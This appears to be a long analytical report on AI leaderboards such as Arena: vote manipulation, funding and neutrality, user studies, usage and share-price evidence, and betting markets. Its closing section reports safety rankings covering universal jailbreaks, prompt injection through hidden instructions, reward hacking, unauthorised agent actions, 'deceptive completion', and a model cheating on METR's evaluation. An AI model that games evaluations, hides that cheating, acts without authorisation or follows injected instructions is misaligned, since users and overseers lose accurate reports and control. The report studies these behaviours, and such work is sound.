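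LMArena replied that the experiment proves nothing about Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that figure comes from models in general and could be lower for a model trained on Arena-like prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but weak evidence of how many points it would add on the leaderboard. It also doesn't show that any company trained a model this way. The researchers infer that companies probably do, because a high rank is valuable to them.

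### How few votes decide first place

Another kind of audit measures how many votes would have to be deleted to change the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a method that searches for the most influential votes, removes them and recalculates the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough for GPT-4-0125-preview to lose first place to GPT-4-1106-preview.

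Deleting two of 57,000 votes was enough to change the leader because the top two models, successive versions of the same product, were practically tied. They were still next to each other in November 2026, at 283rd and 284th. The search also looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and losing two at random would hardly ever matter. In a smaller set of 3,355 votes, where GPT-4 led Claude-v1, changing the leader took 92 deletions, or 2.7% of the total, so the size of the lead evidently mattered more than the number of votes.

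The method finds weaknesses in rankings that margins of error can miss. In some of the datasets, the usual resampling method identified a single leader, but that leader shared first place after a small fraction of the votes was removed. A margin of error doesn't protect against a few careless or dishonest votes.

Dishonest voting is a practical concern, especially since people now bet money on Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues did not study it, but they cite others who did. Huang and colleagues found that manipulating such a leaderboard can be cheap, and both Zhao and colleagues and Min and colleagues found that dishonest votes can raise a chosen model's rank. Arena screens for suspicious voters and automated traffic and limits how often one connection can vote. The studies show that manipulation is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it to reach the top. Outsiders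 would struggle to find out, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases its data.

### A company paid by the labs it ranks

From its start in 2023 until it became a company in April 2025, Arena relied on grants and donations from Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the cloud company Together AI, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor* ("The heart of AI testing is becoming a company"). Its value has since risen fivefold.

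| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No commercial product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) attributes the first valuation to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. The other figures are Arena's own, from its January announcement and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

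The revenue comes from a service launched in September 2025, which sells AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance based on visitors' feedback. In its January announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Arena therefore earns money from the industry whose products it ranks, and it also depends on the labs to supply the models.

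Arena promised to stay neutral when it became a company, and called itself "neutral, open, community-driven" when it raised its first $100 million. At its October funding round, it said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it was starting to take on that role, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* ("Nearly doubled in just ten months: AI evaluation platform Arena's valuation rises to $3.1 billion"). By then it had added a ranking of models' alignment. Arena has also published the code that turns votes into scores, and it funds independent research on evaluation.

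The ranking shows no crude favouritism towards these companies. Google had the top three models on 22 November, but OpenAI and xAI had none in the top 15. Voters don't see the models' names, so a payment can't buy their preference.

Outsiders can check the arithmetic using the published code, but Arena decides how often to show each model, when to retire one and how many private variants to accept from each developer. Singh and colleagues criticised these decisions before Arena had any commercial product. They had to collect votes from the site themselves because the released data left out the private tests. They asked for a regular public record, perhaps quarterly, of all the models tested and removed and how often each had appeared. With that record, outsiders could check whether paying customers get more private tests or more votes than other developers.

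## What users say about benchmarks, and experiments on how rankings sway choices

The flaws in Arena's ranking matter to buyers only if the ranking affects what they choose. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied a model's benchmark rank and measured which model people picked. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with users, experiments that showed people an accuracy figure or a warning label, and studies of hospital and university rankings.

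### Why a high score is not enough

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people based in the United States over Zoom in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included two professors, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few outside academia took a high score as proof that a model was good enough to use.

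A low score had immediate consequences. One scientist described colleagues who traced a drop in a score to a mistake, then worked late to prepare another version before the release. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score usually led only to more testing. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

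The interviewees gave practical reasons for this caution. A team can't predict everything customers will do with a model, so a public test covers only part of what matters. Scores are also hard to interpret. If every model gets 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark, a law firm still doesn't know whether it can rely on any of them. A researcher in medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions poorly predicted performance in a clinic. Several interviewees had therefore built their own tests, and one kept the questions secret so that no model could train on them.

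Academics trusted benchmarks more, partly because their careers depended on them. One interviewee said a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. The venture capitalist said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda" and was a poor guide to which start-ups would succeed. That is only one investor's view, but it conflicts with Willison's claim that investors were in effect relying on Arena's scores.

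Benchmarks may influence more decisions than these quotations suggest. The researchers tagged ten interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing some influence and two as describing none. One person could account for several passages, though, and some of the decisions were small ones made during development.

The study has other limits. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, recommendations and social media posts, and ended up with mostly men and few people who had rejected benchmarks altogether. Interviewees may also have wanted to sound careful. The interviews are two years old, and current models are much more capable.

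### Advice from colleagues

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on language processing, the field closest to the models, and the rest used models mainly as tools.

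| What the researchers reported | Number out of eight |
|---|---|
| Relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations | 7 |
| Had known little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| Chose models partly on cost | 5 |
| Used leaderboards to narrow their options | 3 |
| Preferred leaderboards based on votes to fixed benchmarks | 8 |
| Thought that companies could game fixed benchmarks | 7 |
| Wanted leaderboards to show cost | 7 |

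One participant estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their model use. Another trusted colleagues more than outside evaluators, and outside evaluators more than the companies. As in the earlier interviews, academic publishing was an exception. All three language-processing researchers said reviewers expected them to compare their work with the top models, while the others felt no such pressure.

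Sadeghi and colleagues recorded both distrust and use of leaderboards in six of their eight participants, and one participant said they had never checked a ranking. These counts only partly support their conclusion that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. A safer reading is that researchers who knew about leaderboards and distrusted them still found them useful as a rough guide. One participant, for example, used rankings to narrow down which models to consider.

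The unanimous preference for vote-based leaderboards should also be interpreted cautiously. The interviewers showed participants examples of vote-based and benchmark-based leaderboards, so those who had barely heard of leaderboards were giving a first impression. Participants found votes easier to understand than benchmark scores, and one didn't know what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. Some also believed that Arena reflected how people really use models, but its voters may not want what a given reader wants. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI.

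Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and see how the ranking changes. The researchers report that it helped the ten practitioners who tried it look beyond the overall rank. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the tool led anyone to a better choice.

Interviews can easily miss a leaderboard's influence, because a colleague's advice may itself be based on one. Suppose one member of a laboratory follows Arena closely and switches to the top model, and seven others copy the choice. All seven could truthfully tell an interviewer that they relied on a recommendation. Several Waterloo participants waited for other people to adopt a new model before trying it, and the study doesn't trace what those early users relied on. Leaderboards therefore probably affect more people than the number who name one as their main source.

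### Experiments that vary a model's stated accuracy

An experiment can avoid this problem by showing different figures to randomly chosen groups and recording what people do. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, the workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

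Some workers received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure. Halfway through, all the workers learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 cases right.

The table shows how much of the variation between workers the stated accuracy explained.

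| Measure of trust | Before workers saw the model's results | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| How often the final answer matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often workers switched to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trust that workers reported | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The stated figure clearly affected what people did, but other differences between people mattered much more. Seeing the model's results reduced the figure's effect by about four-fifths. Offering some workers ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

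Small differences in stated accuracy had little effect. Almost all the clear differences in behaviour were between workers who saw 90% or 95% and those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. This suggests that a one-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's would change little if people saw each score separately. But a leaderboard shows scores together and in order, so even a tiny lead puts one model visibly on top. Each worker in this experiment saw only one model, so the results don't show how people respond to rank.

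Yin and colleagues then tested whether direct experience could cancel out the effect of a model's stated accuracy. In a second experiment, 757 people read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw that it got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect result, people still followed the "90%" model more often. After the poor result, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the higher figure still increased trust even after people saw the model get only 55% right.

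The workers gave a lot of weight to a small trial. An accuracy of 80% on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points, by the formula used earlier for benchmark scores, while the researchers had measured the stated accuracies on 500 cases. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment and called such heavy reliance on a few results potentially irrational. Relying on a small trial may make more sense for someone choosing an AI model, because a short trial on their own documents can be more relevant than a large public benchmark. The trial would still be too small to separate two models of similar quality.

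*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with a model's help. Their trust fell only slightly as the model's claimed accuracy dropped from 87% to 50%. Even a claim of 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, produced more trust than no claim at all. Yin and colleagues, who used a different task, found no such benefit from stating a low figure, so the effect may depend on the task.

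Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, studied a choice closer to a buyer's decision. They showed people pairs of algorithms for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, varied the algorithms' properties at random and asked which one people preferred. According to Yin and colleagues, the three properties that mattered most were accuracy, the amount of training data and who had produced the algorithm. If AI buyers behave similarly, they might weigh a developer's reputation against its benchmark scores.

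### Showing people the uncertainty

Leaderboards could more prominently display error bars, which show how precisely a benchmark has measured a model's average score. The existing experiments on uncertainty instead show participants how confident a model is in each individual answer.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which 72 people, who were right 65% of the time on their own, had help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing the model's confidence made people trust it more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%. The reported statistics imply that showing confidence explained about 7% of the variation in trust not explained by other factors.

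*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals while a system recommended answers. Each of four kinds of information about the system increased trust in its recommendations. People also followed wrong recommendations on tasks that most people got right unaided, even when the system indicated low confidence.

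In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, a model's confidence strongly affected whether people believed its predictions but had no reliable effect on whether they followed them. Confidence explained 11.1% of the variation in belief and at most 0.5% of the variation in how often people followed the model. Stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in reported trust but less than 1% of the variation in how often people followed the model.

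A clearer explanation may not change behaviour either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily lead them to rely on it more appropriately. Similarly, a buyer shown error bars might understand that two models are statistically tied and still choose the one listed first.

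### Labels and audits

Safety information often reaches the public as a label or a grade. The largest recent experiment on labels, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested 2,610 people with an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. One group saw no label, a second saw a notice that the system was AI, a third saw a warning that it flattered users, and a fourth saw a warning that also described the effects of flattery.

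The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. A person who saw no label would report more moral trust than a person who saw the flattery warning about 55% of the time. The drop in performance trust was below 0.15, which the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had even less effect on how far the system's advice swayed people.

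Favourable labels have had mixed results. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent than those who read about "reliable" AI, but the two groups' judgements of specific situations did not differ significantly. The experiment had no unlabelled condition, so it doesn't show how either word compares with no label.

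*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites an experiment in which labels increased trust in AI, while *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites another in which certification labels had no effect. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only when people doubt a system, because it adds little once they trust it. If so, an independent safety test might increase trust in an unknown developer more than in a famous one. None of these experiments tested that by showing buyers a real evaluator's findings on rival AI models.

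### Hospital and university rankings

Research on other rankings offers better evidence of how rank itself affects choices. Pope (2009), in *Reacting to rankings*, studied how the hospital rankings in the US magazine *U.S. News & World Report* affected patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Changes in rank altered the average hospital's number of non-emergency Medicare patients by 5% from one year to the next. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, a hospital department that rose one place within its state gained 6.8% more patients on average, and the effect was largest for heart problems.

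A hospital that rises in the ranking may also have grown or improved, so the extra patients might have come anyway. One of Pope's checks used emergency patients, who have little say in where they are treated. If a hospital had gained patients because the local population grew, its emergency admissions should have risen too. They barely changed with rank, which suggests that the extra patients came because they, or their doctors, had chosen the hospital. This check alone can't rule out that they had heard about better care from another source.

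Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, separated the effect of rank from that of quality by comparing two ways *U.S. News* presented universities. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, rising one place increased a university's applications by one percentage point. When it listed universities alphabetically, rank had no effect, even though the magazine still gave readers data on quality and explained how to calculate the ranking. Because the format mattered, applicants were apparently responding to the rank the magazine had calculated and displayed rather than to the quality data.

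A page break in a ranking can also affect people's choices. American universities received 2% to 6% fewer applications when they dropped out of the top 50, where the first page of the printed ranking ended, even though there was no matching drop in quality.

One finding that probably carries over to AI leaderboards is that people can react to a displayed rank beyond the information behind it. A table sorted by score makes first place obvious even when the top two models are practically tied. People might choose differently if the same scores were listed alphabetically, or if models that the test can't separate were grouped together.

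The effect is unlikely to be the same size for AI models. Many people can test two models in an afternoon, whereas a patient can't try several operations and a student can't easily try several universities. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, direct experience removed most of the effect of the stated figure. AI rankings also differ from one another and can change within weeks, while *U.S. News* publishes its rankings once a year. A company that signs a long contract after a brief comparison is more like the student, so rank may affect it more than it affects someone who can switch chatbots at any time.

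### Surveys of buyers and the public

Recent independent surveys have focused on questions other than how many people consult benchmarks. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions varied in price and in whether staff could read conversations, whether the company could train on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. People gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, and each extra dollar a month made them about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan.

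This shows that people weigh several things at once, and that a high rank would have to compete with a lower price. It doesn't show that price matters more than benchmark results, because the plans didn't include any. No independent survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover what company buyers consult before choosing a model. The interviews with product staff are the closest substitute, but they can't show how common any practice is.

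Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect of rank directly by adding a leaderboard position to each subscription, varying it independently of price and quality, and calculating how much more people would pay for a model in first place. They could also test the effect of independent evaluations this way. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) already uses a similar design for hiring software. Job seekers choose between pairs of systems that differ in how often they wrongly reject qualified applicants, whether an independent bias audit is available, and four other features. For AI models, the most useful version would show some buyers the scores with ranks and others the same scores with error bars, then let them try the models and record whether they changed their minds.

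## What usage, share prices and betting markets show

People reveal something about how they judge AI models when they pay to use one, trade a developer's shares or bet on a ranking. Usage records can show which models customers chose and what they paid, but not why. Share prices can show how investors revalued a company on a particular day, but the change may reflect several pieces of news. Betting prices measure only what traders expect a particular leaderboard to show.

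### Which models customers pay for

Most of the public evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of competing models. It handles about 2% of the text that AI models process worldwide, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). Nearly half of its recent traffic was for programming, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly.

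*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's figures with records of business customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It measured quality by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was based on eight benchmarks. The index covered only about half of the models on OpenRouter, but those models handled 87% of the traffic.

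A model's score was a poor guide to its price. Across 152 models in December 2025, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4% higher, but the score alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Models with the same score differed in price by a factor of up to 100. Demirer and colleagues could explain 42% of the variation when they also accounted for whether a model was open, whether it was a reasoning model, and how much text it could take in at once.

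The 10% figure describes what sellers charge, not how much of usage scores explain. The evidence on usage is less direct. In December 2025 the best model scored above 70 on the index, but 90% of the traffic went to models that scored about 60 or less. Most customers therefore didn't use the highest-scoring model, probably because a cheaper one was good enough. Traffic figures somewhat exaggerate this because people use cheap models in bulk. Measuring spending instead would give expensive models more weight.

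Customers also wanted higher quality for some jobs than for others. The models they used for programming averaged a score of 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. They paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search-engine marketing and 17 cents for translation. No model led in every category. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, used only the OpenRouter data and again found that no single model dominated.

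Customers moved quickly to new models. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had existed in February of that year. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. xAI took customers from both after releasing a fast, cheap coding model in August.

A new benchmark leader could therefore win customers within weeks, but these shifts don't show that its scores were the reason, because a launch also changes the product, the price and the publicity. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became one of the most popular models on OpenRouter in early 2025 without being near the top of the benchmarks, because it was fast and cheap for its quality.

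### A lower-scoring model that kept its customers

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained the most popular model in both coding tools it examined, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Gemini was less popular even though it cost less, at $1.25 per million tokens against $3, and scored higher on Aider's polyglot coding benchmark, at 72.9% against 60.4%.

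This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it first appears. Fradkin's data end on 11 April 2025, about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached OpenRouter, and the first version there limited how much each developer could use it. The two models were also scored in different settings, because Claude was tested without extended reasoning, while Gemini reasons before it answers. Demirer and colleagues followed the same launch for longer and found that Gemini gained ground while demand for Claude levelled off. Some customers may have needed time to switch.

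Anthropic's own upgrades had a much faster effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. If most customers had been choosing models by comparing benchmark scores, a better Claude should have drawn them from rival companies too.

Loyalty to the Anthropic brand would explain this pattern, and so would a strength in coding that both versions of Claude shared and public benchmarks missed. Demirer and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for why many customers kept using Claude 3.7 after the later launch of Claude 4. But those customers might also have put off updating software that already worked.

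### Paying more for closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared open models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. It measured quality with benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and data from Arena. Closed models scored only about 10% higher, and open models usually caught up within three to six months. Closed models still handled 80% of OpenRouter's traffic on average, though they cost about six times as much.

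Part of that traffic went to closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open model. Nagle and Yue calculated that if all of these customers had switched to the better-scoring open model, average prices would have fallen by more than 70% and customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

The $24.8 billion figure is extrapolated from a marketplace with just under 1% of the market, and Nagle and Yue's other methods gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. It also counts as a saving only if price and benchmark scores cover everything a customer cares about, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't. Some open models classed as better may have been statistically tied with the closed ones.

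The preference for closed models also changes over time. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open models stayed below 30% of traffic, but their detailed figures show the share rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December.

Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons for choosing a closed model that costs more and scores lower, including trust in a brand, the cost of switching and reluctance to use foreign models. They could not separate these reasons with their data, but other studies help narrow them down.

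**Switching between models** should be easy on OpenRouter, which gives developers one interface for every model. Borri and colleagues found that the average account had used more than five models and that 70% had used at least two companies' models. Switching may be harder elsewhere. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their usage into one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives and then settling on a favourite. That fits the interviews in which a high score led mainly to more testing.

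**Integration** means that a tool works best with the model its makers designed it around. This could keep customers on a lower-scoring model, but it did not tie them all to one developer in Fradkin's data, where users of the same coding tool chose models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Price does matter to these customers. Among companies hosting the same open model, a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more usage. OpenRouter's software sometimes picks the host automatically, so the difference doesn't come only from customers' choices. Still, it suggests that people who pay six times as much for a closed model don't see the open one as an equal substitute.

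**Unmeasured quality** has the best support, which comes from Caoui's *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025). The study used Arena's blind votes, so brand could not influence the results. Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores, so the scores capture something people want. But voters also differed in their tastes for tone, readability and layout, which benchmarks rarely measure. Models with higher coding scores did better on coding and mathematics prompts and worse on writing and casual conversation.

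Caoui used these preferences to estimate how much more valuable the available models became to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025. Improvements in "intelligence", measured by benchmark scores, reasoning and the amount of text a model could take in, accounted for 61% of the gain, and the rest came from style. For coding, intelligence accounted for 71%. These estimates are preliminary and cover chatbot users, whose preferences may differ from those of developers on OpenRouter.

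Brand could still affect people's choices when they can see the models' names. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to have the same customers choose between the same answers, first with the names hidden and then with them visible. Usage data also doesn't show whether a customer picked a model because it topped a benchmark or because they tried it and liked it without ever seeing the score.

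### Alphabet's shares after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it immediately ranked first on Arena. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 3% the next day and about 6% on 24 November. The timing alone doesn't show that the ranking caused these gains.

Economists test such claims with an event study. They first measure how closely a share has followed the wider market in the past, then use that relationship to predict its return around the event. Whatever the prediction can't account for is the abnormal return:

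abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. On 24 November the Nasdaq index rose about 2.7%. If Alphabet normally moved one for one with the index (a β of 1 and an α of zero), its abnormal return that day was about 3.6%, not 6%.

Even the 3.6% can't be credited to a benchmark. Google had added Gemini 3 to its search engine on launch day and reviewers had spent a week trying it, so investors could have been reacting to either. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company then run by Warren Buffett, had disclosed a large stake in Alphabet four days before the launch. A week after the launch, news that Meta might buy Google's AI chips gave investors another reason to buy Alphabet shares.

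The market index is also an imperfect yardstick when one company's news affects its rivals. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example in which bad news for the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD. AMD's rise lifts the industry index, which raises Intel's predicted return and makes Intel's abnormal loss look too large. Similarly, if Gemini 3 pushed down the shares of Google's rivals, it would have lowered the index and made Alphabet's abnormal gain look too large.

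Averaging over many launches reduces the effect of coincidences. Borri and colleagues did this for 29 releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 releases by other companies. They ranked listed firms of all kinds by how closely each firm's share price had followed the growth of AI usage on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. They did not examine the developers' own shares.

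In the five trading days after a release by one of the five leading developers, shares in the 20% of firms most tied to AI usage outperformed shares in the least tied 20% by 1.7%. Adjusting for other common influences on share prices cut the difference to 0.9%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Releases by other companies had a smaller effect. Some of the rise came before the releases, either because investors had anticipated them or because something else was lifting the same shares.

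The study is reasonable evidence that major launches change investors' views of which firms will gain from AI. It can't show whether benchmark results matter, because it sorts releases by developer rather than by score, so a Meta model that topped no ranking counts as much as a Google model that topped several.

A cheap model can move share prices even if it isn't the best. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) studied the release of DeepSeek's open model in January 2025. US firms with the most to gain or lose from generative AI outperformed the least exposed firms by an average of 1.2%. The effect was stronger among firms that were short of money or worried about protecting their own data, which suggests investors valued a cheaper model that firms could run themselves.

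*Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an unsigned analysis from Synopticon Research, tests the effect of benchmark records directly, but its statistics are unreliable. It examined 392 cases where a model set a new high score on one of 46 benchmarks. Its main finding is that markets don't react to these records, but its own table marks the share-price effect as statistically significant for all four companies listed.

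The analysis seems to have counted one movement in Microsoft's share price four times, since its four Microsoft events have exactly the same return. This probably happened because one launch can break several records on the same day. It is the same mistake as treating five questions about one passage as five independent tests. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no listed shares to study, so the analysis uses Microsoft's shares to stand in for OpenAI.

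### Betting on first place

The betting site Polymarket offers monthly bets on which company will have the best AI model. A share in a company pays $1 if that company wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance of winning.

The rules define the best model as the one in first place on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time. Only the company matters, so a near-tie between two Google models doesn't affect the result. If models from two companies are tied, alphabetical order can decide the winner, in which case Anthropic would beat Google and Google would beat OpenAI.

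The price is therefore a forecast of Arena's table, and it can be an excellent one while giving little information about the models' quality. Suppose two companies' top models are four points apart on the last day of the month, and each score has a margin of error of seven points. If nothing else is known about the two models, the chance that voters really prefer the leader is about 79%. But scores based on thousands of votes change little in a day, so traders could sensibly pay 95 cents or more for a share in the leading company.

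A model with a four-point lead should win 50.6% of its matches against its rival, but the bet still pays out in full. *Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a note from the bank MUFG to its clients, warns that the difference between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. A news story that quotes the betting odds as a company's chance of having "the best AI" presents a prediction about a leaderboard as a claim about technology.

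Trading on Polymarket's monthly bet came to about $36 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. These totals count a share again each time it changes hands, so they are larger than the amount that depends on the final result. The drop of almost 90% could reflect less interest in rankings, but traders also have little reason to bet when the winner looks obvious.

Even the smaller total gives people outside AI companies a reason to interfere with the votes. Some models near the top of Arena in November had about 16,000 votes. For a model with that many, roughly 100 extra wins would raise its score by about two points, enough to decide the bet in a very close month. Arena's screening makes interference harder, and no public evidence shows that anyone has interfered to win a bet.

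Inside information is a simpler way to profit. Employees of an AI company may know that a stronger model is about to be released and how an unreleased version scored in private tests on Arena. Arena's staff know this for every company. They also decide when to add a new model to the public leaderboard, and a one-day delay at the end of the month could change which bets pay out.

The bets probably add little to the developers' motives, because companies already wanted first place for the publicity and a few million dollars is trivial compared with their revenue. The bets mainly put pressure on Arena, which has to defend its results against people who gain from small errors. Betting sites could reduce that pressure by using a model's average score over several weeks, or by splitting the payout when the gap between the leading companies' scores is within Arena's margins of error.

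## Comparing models by safety tests

Traders can bet on which AI model is best because they all accept first place on Arena's leaderboard as the answer. A bet on which model is safest would be much harder to settle. In the second half of 2026, three organisations published rankings covering different parts of safety, and they put different models first.

In July, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It ranks four models by how well they resisted attempts to get their help with weapons or cyberattacks. In October, Arena introduced an index of how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, behave in real use. The index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", or claiming to have finished an unfinished task (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026).

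In December the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model engages in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures how often attackers can manipulate a model by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email.

| Test | Best results reported | Other results |
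|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI: broad safeguard failures found | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 249; Grok 4.5: 448 |
| Gray Swan: reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Grok 4.7: 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| Gray Swan: hidden instructions | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
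| Arena: agents in real use | Several OpenAI models | Claude Opus 5.5: 6th; Claude Fable: 9th |

Kimi's Gray Swan figure comes from Fakti.bg, and the others come from iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The Arena ranks are preliminary, and UA.News reported them without scores, so the gap between first and sixth place is unknown.

OpenAI has a model in first place, alone or tied, in three of the four rows. But Google leads on hidden instructions, which should matter most to a company whose agent reads incoming email. Google's results also come from different versions (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models), so they don't show how Gemini 4 Carbon would have done on FAR.AI's test.

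A model can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. GPT-5.6 Sol had no broad failures in FAR.AI's test, but its frequent cheating undermined METR's time-horizon estimate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that future models might get better at hiding it.

### How FAR.AI counted failures

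A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets past a model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a library of known components, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. They tried all 1,500 on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

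Testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. A second round used 24 requests, and the researchers used all 72 only for jailbreaks that passed both rounds.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided jailbreaks |
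|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

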